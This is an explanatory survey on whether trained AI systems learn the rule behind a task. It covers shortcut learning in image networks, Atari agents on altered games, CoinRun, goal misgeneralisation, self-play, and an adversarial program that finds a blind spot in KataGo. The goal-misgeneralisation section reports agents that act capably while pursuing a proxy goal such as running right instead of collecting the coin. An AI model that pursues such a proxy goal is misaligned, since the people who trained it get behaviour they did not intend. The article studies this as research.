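# Do systems trained on one task learn the concept behind it? Evidence from changed rules and unfamiliar inputs

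## What it means to learn the concept behind a task, and how a test can show it

In machine learning, programs get their behaviour from data instead of from instructions written by a programmer. Many of the best-known systems are task-specific, meaning that their training data, or the reward that guides their training, come from one task or a narrow family of tasks, such as playing chess, forecasting the weather or naming the objects in photographs. Some match or beat human experts, but they may not have learned the concept behind the task, which is the general rule that gives the right answer for every instance, including those not seen in training. A person who has learned to add can add two numbers that nobody has added before. To test whether a trained system can do something similar, researchers change the inputs, the size of the problem, the rules or the goal, and measure how well the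 system still performs.

Nearly all the systems discussed here are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training gradually changes to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, the network chooses actions and receives a numerical reward, such as points in a game, rather than correct answers to copy. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is a neural network for sequences of words, moves or digits in which each position can draw information directly from other positions.

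### Two rules that agree on every sum so far

A system is trained on a finite number of examples. The training distribution is how likely different inputs are to appear among them, and developers usually hold back some examples from the same distribution to test the finished system. A high score on these in-distribution examples shows that the system has done more than memorise its training set, but not which rule it uses, because many rules can give the same answers throughout the distribution and different answers outside it.

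The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the standard illustration in 1982, in a book on Wittgenstein. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply it to language models. Suppose that a learner has only ever added numbers below 57. Its record fits ordinary addition. It fits just as well a made-up operation that Kripke named "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
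x quus y = 5, otherwise

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 30 | 42 | 42 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

There are 57 × 57 = 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. Suppose developers train a network on 2,500 of them and test it on the other 749. The network will score 100% on both sets whether it computes plus or quus. Only a pair from outside that range, such as 68 and 57, can show which one it computes. Such a pair is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it is of a kind that could not appear in training or could appear only very rarely.

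An answer of 125 eliminates this version of quus, but not one that departs from addition at 1,000 instead of 57. For any finite list of test questions, some other version passes them all. Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a finite OOD test does not establish that a model has the rule either. Kripke's sceptic goes further and asks what fact about a speaker's past makes it true that the speaker ever meant plus. One reply is that the speaker was disposed to answer 125, but the sceptic then asks what makes that a disposition to add. Kripke's own answer was that the way a community corrects its members determines which continuation counts as right.

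Research on trained networks doesn't need to settle that dispute. No experiment can be expected to exclude every conceivable rival to addition, and people also learn to add from finitely many sums. But an experiment can exclude particular rivals, and it is most useful when the rival was plausible to begin with. The hypothesis that a network adds correctly only up to the lengths that occurred in training is far more plausible than the hypothesis that a schoolchild has learned quus, and experiments with longer sums have found networks that fail in this way.

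### Why the data cannot choose

Two results from the 1990s, by David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer, generalise the point. If a yes-or-no task has ten possible inputs and a learner is given the right labels for seven of them, the other three can be labelled in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and all eight complete labellings fit the training data perfectly. Whatever the learner guesses for one of the three, four of the eight labellings agree with the guess and four disagree. Its average score on the unseen inputs, over all eight labellings, is therefore 50%, the same as flipping a coin. This is the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning. In its general form, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples over all binary classification problems.

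So if a network learns plus and not quus, the explanation must include more than the sums. It must also include the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some of the functions that fit its data over others. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, identify this bias with the functions a learner tends to arrive at when it extrapolates from limited data. A neural network's bias comes from its design, its training procedure and the way its inputs are written down. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target function. Performance therefore depends on how well the learner's preferences match the problems it meets.

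The theorem averages over all labellings with equal weight, and nearly all of those are noise, so it does not prove that generalisation is hopeless. Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. The chance that a random string of bits has a program at least k bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(1−k), which is about one in half a million for a saving of 20 bits. Real datasets compress by far more than 20 bits. Their evidence suggests that neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns. Even image networks had a measurable bias towards the true labels over random ones when the researchers fed them tables of airline delays rearranged as pictures. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) had already argued in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that one universal bias towards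 simplicity can succeed on all structured problems.

A preference for short programs favours plus over quus, which needs an extra condition and an extra number. But this is limited reassurance, because what is simple for a network depends on its design and training inputs, and a cue that happens to sort the training examples correctly may be simpler to learn than the rule. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish poor learning of some whole class of problems, which is the subject of the theorem, from poor answers on inputs from outside the training distribution, which theory doesn't settle and which must be studied by experiment.

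### Four ways to change a task

In an input shift, the inputs change while the correct rule stays the same. For example, a program that learned to recognise birds from photographs taken at noon might be tested on photographs taken at dusk. A sparrow is still a sparrow at dusk, so a sharp drop in accuracy means that the program depended on something that daylight supplied. However, the drop may occur because the dusk photographs don't contain enough information for anyone to identify the bird. If the program succeeds, the test shows only that it doesn't depend on bright light, and it may still depend on other features of the training photographs.

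Testing a system on larger problems is an especially useful input shift because the rule's exact requirements are known at every size. For example, a network that has learned to sort lists of ten numbers can be tested on a list of a hundred. If a system applies the right procedure but makes an error on one step in a hundred, it will complete 10 steps without error about 90% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time (0.99 to the 100th power). A gradual decline in accuracy is therefore compatible with having learned the rule but executing it imperfectly. A collapse just past the longest training example is much harder to explain this way.

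A rule change alters the correct answer or best action for some inputs, as in a version of noughts and crosses where three in a row loses. A network whose only input is the board cannot detect the new rule, so it will go on completing rows, as would a person who hadn't been told. Failure after an unannounced rule change is therefore weaker evidence that a system lacks the concept than failure where the old rule still holds. The experiment becomes informative when the system has information about the change, through a description it can process, a few games with feedback, or a search procedure that already contains the new rules. Success then suggests that the system's knowledge of the game comes in parts that it can recombine, but it may also mean that the variant was in the training data.

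Moving the goal can show which of two goals an agent learned when training rewarded both equally. If a maze's exit was always in the top right corner during training, going to the exit and going to the corner earned identical rewards, much as plus and quus gave identical sums. If the exit is then moved elsewhere, in plain view, an agent that walks to the empty corner did not learn the intended goal. It may still have learned to find its way through mazes very well, so the result is little evidence about its skill. If the new goal appears only in the experimenter's scoring and not in anything the agent receives, the test has the same defect as an unannounced rule change.

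### A cat with the skin of an elephant

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but is not part of the rule. The best-known demonstration involves convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. In the 2010s many researchers assumed that these networks recognised objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used software that transfers the style of one image to another to combine 160 pictures of objects in 16 categories with 48 pictures of textures such as fur. This produced 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, including one with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified the images, as did people who saw each one for 300 milliseconds.

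The measure was shape bias, the share of answers that matched the shape among those that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people. Among the networks, it was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50's most probable label for the cat image was "Indian elephant".

Texture was enough to do well on ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show much shape, had the correct label among its top five guesses 70% of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures in the training photographs with those of randomly chosen paintings, the same ResNet-50 design reached a shape bias of 81%. The design was therefore capable of using shape, but the original training data did little to encourage it.

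Scores on this test have risen a great deal since. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports 87% for a very large image transformer. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), image generators turned into classifiers scored between 92% and 99%, which is the human range. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues found lower scores for models that combine vision with language, roughly 53% to 74% on multiple-choice questions. Smaller models can also score high. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu, Thorat and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on images that began blurred, pale and low in contrast, like an infant's view, and sharpened over the course of training. It scored 90% to 94% on two datasets. *Language Guidance for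 Supervised Vision Training* (2026), using its own small cue-conflict set, still finds the old preference in conventional image networks with standard training, and finds less of it where language guides the training.

A high score on cue conflict does not guarantee that a network handles shape as people do. Lu and colleagues also used scenes whose elements together form the outline of an object. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, which does well on cue conflict, named the hidden shape in 14% of these scenes, compared with 36% for their own network. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) built pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches, which form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. They counted a pair as correct only if the model named both animals.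 Training on altered textures brought little or no gain on this test, though the best of the 86 models came close to human scores.

Several researchers now also doubt the original diagnosis of texture bias. The cue-conflict images spread the texture over the background, and *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) shows that ResNet-50's preference for texture rises with the amount of background visible. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time instead of putting two in conflict. Without texture, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the picture into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, it kept 28%, against 76% for people and 62% for a ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe. On this evidence, the older networks' shortcut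 was to rely on local shape more than on texture. There is still a gap between people and the older networks, which ordinary accuracy on ImageNet had not revealed.

### What makes the comparison fair

The dispute over those images arose even though Geirhos and colleagues had used only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly, so that a wrong answer on a mixed image could not come from an inability to recognise the original cat. Any test of what a system has learned needs at least this kind of matched in-distribution score. Matching also matters when comparing systems. Doshi and colleagues found two image transformers with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, 76% and 75%, but one solved 24% of the anagram pairs and the other 78%.

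They also tested people on the same images. Without such a baseline, a low score on a changed task may only mean that the task has become nearly impossible. For games, a program that searches ahead under the current rules can replace the human baseline, since it shows whether a changed position can be won. In their work on physics and board games, Vafa and colleagues measure the model's extrapolations from a small dataset against an "oracle" that has direct access to the true state of the problem.

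The hardest requirement to satisfy is that the change should not make the task harder in some irrelevant way. Geirhos and colleagues first tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did far worse than people. They turned to cue conflict because the networks had trained only on photographs and might have done badly simply because drawings were unfamiliar. This did not fully solve the problem. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let convolutional networks choose among all the labels they had trained on, and the top answer matched the shape in only 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. Most of the time the networks recognised neither. The shape-bias ratio does not show this, because a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. On cleaner images, with a measure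 that also credits near misses, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, which is effectively no preference. Some experiments with Atari video games avoid the difficulty by making the changed task easier by any human standard.

Final answers can also overstate what a system has learned. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a language model, an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked it to write out every intermediate state. With five-digit numbers it got 90 of 100 sums right, but its written steps followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. This is a reason to examine the working wherever it is available, though it doesn't prove that the model cannot add, since it may have had some other sound method.

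### Immediate success and quick adaptation

Researchers can test a system on a changed task in two ways, which reports of results often fail to distinguish. In a zero-shot test, the system gets no further training and no examples of the changed task. In the other kind of test, researchers first fine-tune the system, which means training the finished network further, usually on a small new dataset. Zero-shot success is more direct evidence that the system already had what the changed task requires, provided that the old rule still holds or the system can read the new one. After fine-tuning, success may be partly due to the new examples. The ResNet-50 that learned shape from repainted photographs is the extreme case. It trained on the altered images from the start, so its score is evidence of what the design can learn rather than what the original network had learned.

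Adaptation is still worth measuring, and after a rule change it may be the only fair thing to measure. One can compare the experienced network with a fresh network of the same design that trains on the same few examples. If the experienced network needs far fewer of them, something from the old task has carried over. Vafa and colleagues also examine how it carries over. They fine-tune a model on many small artificial datasets, each consistent with the true laws of the domain, and examine its predictions for inputs outside those datasets. For instance, two game records that lead to the same board should get the same prediction. A model that represents the board only as a list of past moves can learn each small dataset perfectly and still fail that check.

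## Video-game agents when the game is made easier or the goal is moved

In the 2010s, games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, became the standard test for reinforcement learning. An agent receives the last few frames of the screen, chooses a joystick action and gets the game's points as its reward. One of the first successful agents was DQN, which DeepMind presented in 2015. Its network estimates how many points each action will eventually bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. By 2020, agents had passed the human reference scores on every game in the usual collection. But researchers normally tested agents on the same games they had trained on, so a shortcut could go unnoticed.

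### A raised paddle and faster traffic

An early test used Breakout, a game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained A3C, then one of the strongest agents, on the standard game and tested it with the paddle a few pixels higher. It averaged 0.60 points per game, and 11.10 when they added inputs marking which pixels belonged to the ball, bricks, walls and paddle. The researchers' own program scored 36.33 on standard Breakout and 41.42 with the raised paddle.

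The Schema Network learns small rules of cause and effect, such as that a ball touching the paddle moves upwards in the next frame, rather than which action to take on each screen. To choose its moves, it picks a reward that seems reachable and works backwards through the rules to find actions that lead to it. Raising the paddle changes the best moves but not the laws of motion, so the program can plan new moves without further training.

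These scores are weaker evidence against A3C than they appear, because Kansky and colleagues do not report its score on standard Breakout, so the size of its drop is unknown. A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later became customary, and its scores with the raised paddle had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so it may have played poorly even on the standard game. In a better-matched experiment, both systems trained until they stopped improving on a version where some brick colours added a point and others subtracted one. The researchers then put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network averaged 5.77 points, while A3C averaged −3.80, or 1.55 with the extra inputs, and did not favour the good side.

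Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested DQN on the alternative modes that the makers of many Atari games included for human players. They trained DQN for 50 million frames in a game's default mode, then tested it in other modes without further training. They also trained new networks for 50 million frames in each of those other modes, which gives a rough idea of the score DQN could have reached there.

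| Altered mode | DQN trained in the default mode | DQN trained in the altered mode |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, more and faster vehicles, including buses | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 258.9 | 753.6 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and going up while avoiding the cars works in every mode. DQN scored about 31 in the default mode but 0.2 in the mode with buses, where repeating the best single action for the whole game scored 5.0. When Farebrother and colleagues tested the network at intervals during training, its scores in the bus mode rose and then fell, while its scores in the default mode were still improving. Later training had apparently tuned the network to details of the default traffic and weakened any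 more general skill it had learned.

Earlier training could still help a network learn the new mode, however. The researchers trained another DQN with two standard remedies for overfitting, a penalty on large weights and the random switching-off of parts of the network during training. Before any fine-tuning, it still scored only 5.8 in the mode with buses. After 50 million frames of fine-tuning in that mode, it reached 25.4, whereas a network trained from scratch had reached 7.5 after 100 million. Some of this head start may simply come from a habit of walking upwards, which leads the chicken to its first rewards sooner.

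Most of these modes also make the game harder, so part of each drop may be due to the added difficulty rather than a defect in what DQN had learned.

### Overwriting the game's memory

A later project dealt with this problem by making the games easier. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended the set to more than 200 variations on more than 30 games and used it to compare agents with people. The games' source code is not public, so the researchers couldn't rewrite the rules directly. Instead, their software overwrites chosen cells of the console's memory while the game runs. For example, it can recolour a character or stop a car by fixing or changing the value that stores the character's colour or the car's speed.

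Freeway shows why it is useful to test agents on simplified games. If an agent's score halves when the cars speed up, it may have learned a shortcut, or it may have learned to avoid cars properly but be too slow. If its score halves when the cars stop, slowness can't explain the drop, because an agent that knew how to avoid moving cars should find stationary ones no harder. Blüml and colleagues count a change as a simplification if people score at least as well with it as without it, so an experiment can check whether a variation is easier.

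Their main example is Pong, in which two players move paddles up and down on opposite sides of the screen to return a ball. The score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. The computer opponent moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so throughout training the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. To break this connection, the researchers located the memory cell that controls the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever its value shows that the ball is travelling towards the agent, their software resets the opponent's paddle to its previous position. This keeps the paddle still until the agent has hit the ball back, and leaves the agent's own task unchanged.

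Five of the six agents that played from pixels went from winning to losing heavily. DQN's score, for instance, fell from 19 to −15. The sixth agent, IMPALA, was weaker at the original game, but its score fell only from 9 to 6. According to Blüml and colleagues, the agents had learned to infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues had reached the same diagnosis in 2024. They also showed that the shortcut is easy to miss, because the usual technique for highlighting the parts of the screen that influence a network marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a competent player.

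The collapse shows that the agents depended on the opponent's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of how they used it. Images of a motionless paddle beside an approaching ball were also rare in training, and a network may respond badly to unfamiliar images for many reasons. A more direct test would move the opponent's paddle to a series of wrong heights and check whether the agent's paddle followed it.

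### Agents that fail on an empty road

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games, with one to four variations of each. (Their text gives the total as both 30 and 32, and their detailed list has 32.) Most of the agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original game, about 39 days of continuous play at the console's speed, and none had trained on the variations. The table shows scores for three agents, averaged over the middle half of the results. M-DQN is a later version of DQN. PPO learns a policy directly and changes it in small steps, and IMPALA gathers experience from many copies of the game at once.

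| Game and change | M-DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 20 → −16 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 34 → 0.4 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies or missiles | 13,588 → 81 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing, player's boxer coloured red | 95 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 6,183 → 820 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
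| Ms Pac-Man, different maze | 3,961 → 1,412 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

The Freeway result is the most striking, since crossing a road of stationary cars takes little more than walking. PPO scored 39 when the cars stopped at the edge of the screen, well above its original 31, but failed when they stopped elsewhere. The agent may have learned to wait for a car to pass, which would explain both results. Waiting always worked in training because the car always moved on. But if a network receives only the last few frames and stops in front of a parked car, its input stays the same, so it will probably keep waiting. This habit would work in the original game even if the agent didn't know when a car is dangerous.

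Some of the other drops in score are harder to interpret. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her. She earns points for punching monkeys, picking up fruit and reaching the joey, so even a perfect player might score less when the monkeys are removed. But PPO's typical score was zero, which means that it usually got neither the fruit nor the joey. In Boxing, the PPO agent receives the screen in greyscale, so a red boxer differs from the original one only in brightness and may look more like its opponent. This makes the change harsher for the network than for a person with a colour screen.

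M-DQN's score tripled and IMPALA's rose fivefold when the flying enemies in the shooting game StarGunner stood still. Averaged over all the games, though, every agent did worse on the variations. IMPALA was the most robust of the agents that played from pixels, and its average on the variations still exceeded that of human experts. But it lost more than half of its score on 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also tested on people.

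### How people did

The human players were volunteers aged 18 to 73 from an online research platform. The paper gives their number as 128 in one place and 134 in another, with at least eight for each game. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded the scores, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. The researchers avoided professional players, who might do well at any video game.

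To compare people and agents whose scores differ widely, the researchers calculated each player's relative change after subtracting what random play would earn:

change = [(new score − random score in the variation) − (old score − random score in the original)] ÷ |old score − random score in the original|

If random play earns 20 points in both versions and a player's score falls from 220 to 70, the player's margin over random play falls from 200 points to 50, a change of −75%. A change of −100% means the player now scores no better than random play.

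People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, by a large amount on 11 of them. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also raises the reward for a robbery. They fell notably in Ms Pac-Man, where the variation changes the maze, though every agent's score fell further. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired, or that they too had settled on a safe route that didn't exist in the new maze. Because people's scores fell, the new maze is not a simplification by the researchers' own criterion, although they count it as one. A memorised route is a shortcut like the agents' reliance on the Pong paddle, and it is some evidence that people also overfit when they have seen only one layout.

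The comparison gives people some advantages. They could learn during the 15 minutes of the variation, while the agents' weights were fixed. They always played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice on the original. They were also beginners with much room to improve, whereas an agent that scores 20 out of 21 in Pong has almost none. The rise in people's scores is therefore partly due to practice and should not be compared directly with the fall in the agents' scores. The human results do show that 13 of the variations are not hard for a newcomer who knows the original.

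The human players also had knowledge from outside the games. Adults know before playing Freeway that a parked car won't run anyone over, and they know that a boxer who changes his shorts is still the same boxer. The agents began with random weights and had to learn everything from the screen and the score. But they had much more practice, since 200 million frames is nearly two thousand times what a person sees in half an hour. The experiment therefore compares a system that has only known one version of one game with people who have known many games and many roads. It is good evidence about what this kind of training produces, but it can't separate the effect of the learning method from the effect of such narrow experience.

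Blüml and colleagues conclude that reward alone will not produce agents that understand a task without the right biases and evaluations. The Pong results support a more limited version of this claim. The original game never penalised an agent for following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, so maximising the score gave it no reason to prefer one to the other. The study did not test agents that learn a model of the game and plan with it, such as the Schema Network or Dreamer, a more recent agent that does this with a neural network.

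### Giving the agent objects instead of pixels

If the trouble lies in what the network gets from the raw picture, one remedy is to give it a list of objects. For several agents in the study, software first finds the player, the ball, the cars and other objects, then gives the agent their positions and other properties. SCoBots use this information to choose their actions with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these properties. They had the smallest overall drop in performance of all the agents, about 20%, and their drop was below 30% on 9 of the 15 games in the human study.

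The benefit of object-based input depends on the kind of change. One version of PPO received only black-and-white masks that marked where the objects were. It scored 96 in Boxing both before and after the boxer changed colour, because the masks don't show colour. But in Kangaroo, the same agent's score fell from 8,425 to 0 when the monkeys and missiles were removed. Object-based input leaves out irrelevant details of appearance, but it doesn't show the agent which objects matter or what to do when one that was always there is missing. In Pong, giving an agent the exact positions of both paddles can make it easier for the agent to follow the wrong one, and earlier work found that symbolic agents did so.

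These agents also need people to decide in advance what counts as an object in each game, so the designer supplies part of the abstraction and the network does not have to learn it. Consistent with this, the extra object information in Kansky and colleagues' experiment increased A3C's average score with the raised paddle, but the score stayed far below that of the program that learned rules of cause and effect from such information.

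IMPALA's relative success is harder to interpret. Blüml and colleagues attribute it mainly to its larger image network and to the way it gathers and corrects its experience. But they report in the main text that PPO used the smaller network, and in their description of PPO's training that it used one modelled on IMPALA's. If the training description is right, network design can't explain why the two agents' results differ in Freeway and Pong.

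### Thousands of levels instead of one game

Testing whether narrow experience is to blame requires a game with many versions. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced one called CoinRun. A character starts at the left end of a level and must jump over gaps and avoid monsters to reach a coin at the right end. The coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from a random number, so the supply is practically unlimited and researchers can choose exactly how many levels an agent trains on.

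They trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, of which it played about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. They then tested each agent, without fine-tuning, on new levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a small image network like DQN's and by the larger type of network that IMPALA uses.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
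|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

An agent trained on 100 levels could solve nearly all of them and still fail on a third of new ones, though a person would hardly notice the difference between the old and new levels. The small network needed well over 4,000 training levels before its scores on old and new levels were close. Mazes required even more. An agent trained on 1,000 randomly generated mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes.

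Given these numbers, it would be surprising if Atari agents coped well with changes, since they train on something much closer to a single level than to a hundred. The failure is not inherent in reinforcement learning from pixels, because the same method produced agents that handled new levels as well as old ones. The larger network did better on new levels when there were 500 or more training levels. The usual remedies for overfitting also helped, and of these, adding randomness to the agent's actions helped most.

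But the coin was at the far right of each of those levels, old and new, so the scores could not show whether an agent had learned to collect the coin or to run to the right.

### The coin that the agent ran past

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin at a random reachable place, so that getting the coin and reaching the end of the level were separate goals. The agents still jumped the gaps and avoided the monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

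The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent earns little reward in the new setting because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or moves at random. To distinguish the two, they compare how well an agent's path is explained by movement towards a particular place and by fixed responses to its immediate surroundings. In a simple grid, this method gave a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed to an agent that walked efficiently to where the goal used to be. It gave a probability of 0.07 to an agent that wandered at random once its starting point had changed. The method requires a list of all the goals an agent might have, which is feasible for squares on a grid but not for most real tasks.

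Some agents still get the coin because it is often on their way. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured, as a baseline, how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for this kind of baseline. Without the baseline, the agent's success rate could have been mistaken for a partial grasp of the goal. Even the small difference may only reflect the agent's greater skill at staying alive.

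PPO trains two parts of an agent together: an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming and so guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest near the wall at the end of the level and did not discernibly change when a coin was present. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. An actor that had learned to seek the wall would have stopped there, but this one ran through all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right rather than to go where the coin used to be, while the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned about the coin.

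Two further experiments show that features other than position can also take the place of the goal. In the first, an agent was trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of cases. It is hard to call this a mistake, since nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. In the second, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and chests were twice as common as keys. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Keys had been scarce in the original mazes, so collecting every one was a good way to earn rewards.

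CoinRun's coin is a clearer case, but it too depends partly on what a player already knows. People would go for the coin because they know what coins are for in games of this kind, though the experiment had no human players to confirm this. The agent had no such knowledge, and during training the coin and the right-hand wall predicted its reward equally well. The experiment does show that an agent's skill can carry over to new surroundings when the intended goal does not.

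When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often in the test, and larger shares helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect it wherever it was. Varying the goal's position helped less in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position over a growing area in the top right corner, and the agent kept using the location as a cue until that area was quite large.

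All of these remedies require the developers to know in advance which two features to separate. That is easy with a coin and a wall, but nobody designing Pong for entertainment would have thought that an agent might rely on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. *CoinRun* tests another approach with an agent called ACE, which continues to learn on levels where the coin has moved but receives no reward information there. The paper reports that ACE generalised to the intended goal after practising in the new setting, which makes its success a case of adaptation. The agents that had met a few misplaced coins in training needed no further learning.

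## Self-play programs in Go and Nim

A program for a two-player game can get varied training by playing against itself. Its opponent improves whenever it does, so its games keep reaching new positions, and nobody has to design thousands of levels. This method, called self-play, has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and chess without studying any human games. Such strong play does not by itself show that a program has learned the concepts human players use. Go is a good game for testing this because its basic concepts are easy to state, and Nim is another because a short formula gives the right move in every position.

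### How self-play works

Later self-play programs followed the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017. AlphaZero starts with the rules of the game and a neural network with random weights. For a given position, one part of the network, called the policy network, gives each legal move a probability. Another part, the value network, predicts the result on a scale from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (that player will win).

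Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations. It starts at the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The value network judges this new position, and the program adds the judgement to the running average for each move along the line. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, and each repetition counts as one visit. At every step it follows the move with the highest score:

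score = average value + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has visited the move, N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, and c is a constant. If c is 1 and N is 100, an untried move with a probability of 5% gets a bonus of 0.5, and one with a probability of 0.1% gets 0.01. The search will soon try the first move but may not try the second for a long time.

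The program then usually plays the move with the most visits. When the game ends, every position in it becomes a training example. The value network trains to predict the game's result, and the policy network trains to match the share of visits each move received. Search normally plays better than the policy network alone, so imitating the search improves the network, which in turn improves later searches.

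The training distribution therefore consists of positions that the program's own play leads to. If the value network wrongly rates some kind of position as safe, neither side will exploit the error, because both use the same network. The error loses no games, and the data contain little that could correct it. Developers add some randomness to the choice of moves, but positions that strong play avoids remain rare.

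### A ring of stones that KataGo misjudges

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround more territory than the opponent. An empty point next to a stone along a line is one of its liberties. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it even by moving first. A living group usually encloses two separate empty points, and the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it.

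KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is the strongest freely available Go program. It has beaten ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023; first version 2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. They found that KataGo makes a gross error when its stones form a large ring around a small living group of the opponent's stones.

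If the opponent also surrounds the ring from outside, the ring may be running out of liberties with no way to live. A competent amateur would count the liberties and defend. KataGo tends to play elsewhere, and its value network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until the move before the opponent captures the whole ring. The rule of capture is the same for a ring as for any other group, so this is a failure under an input shift.

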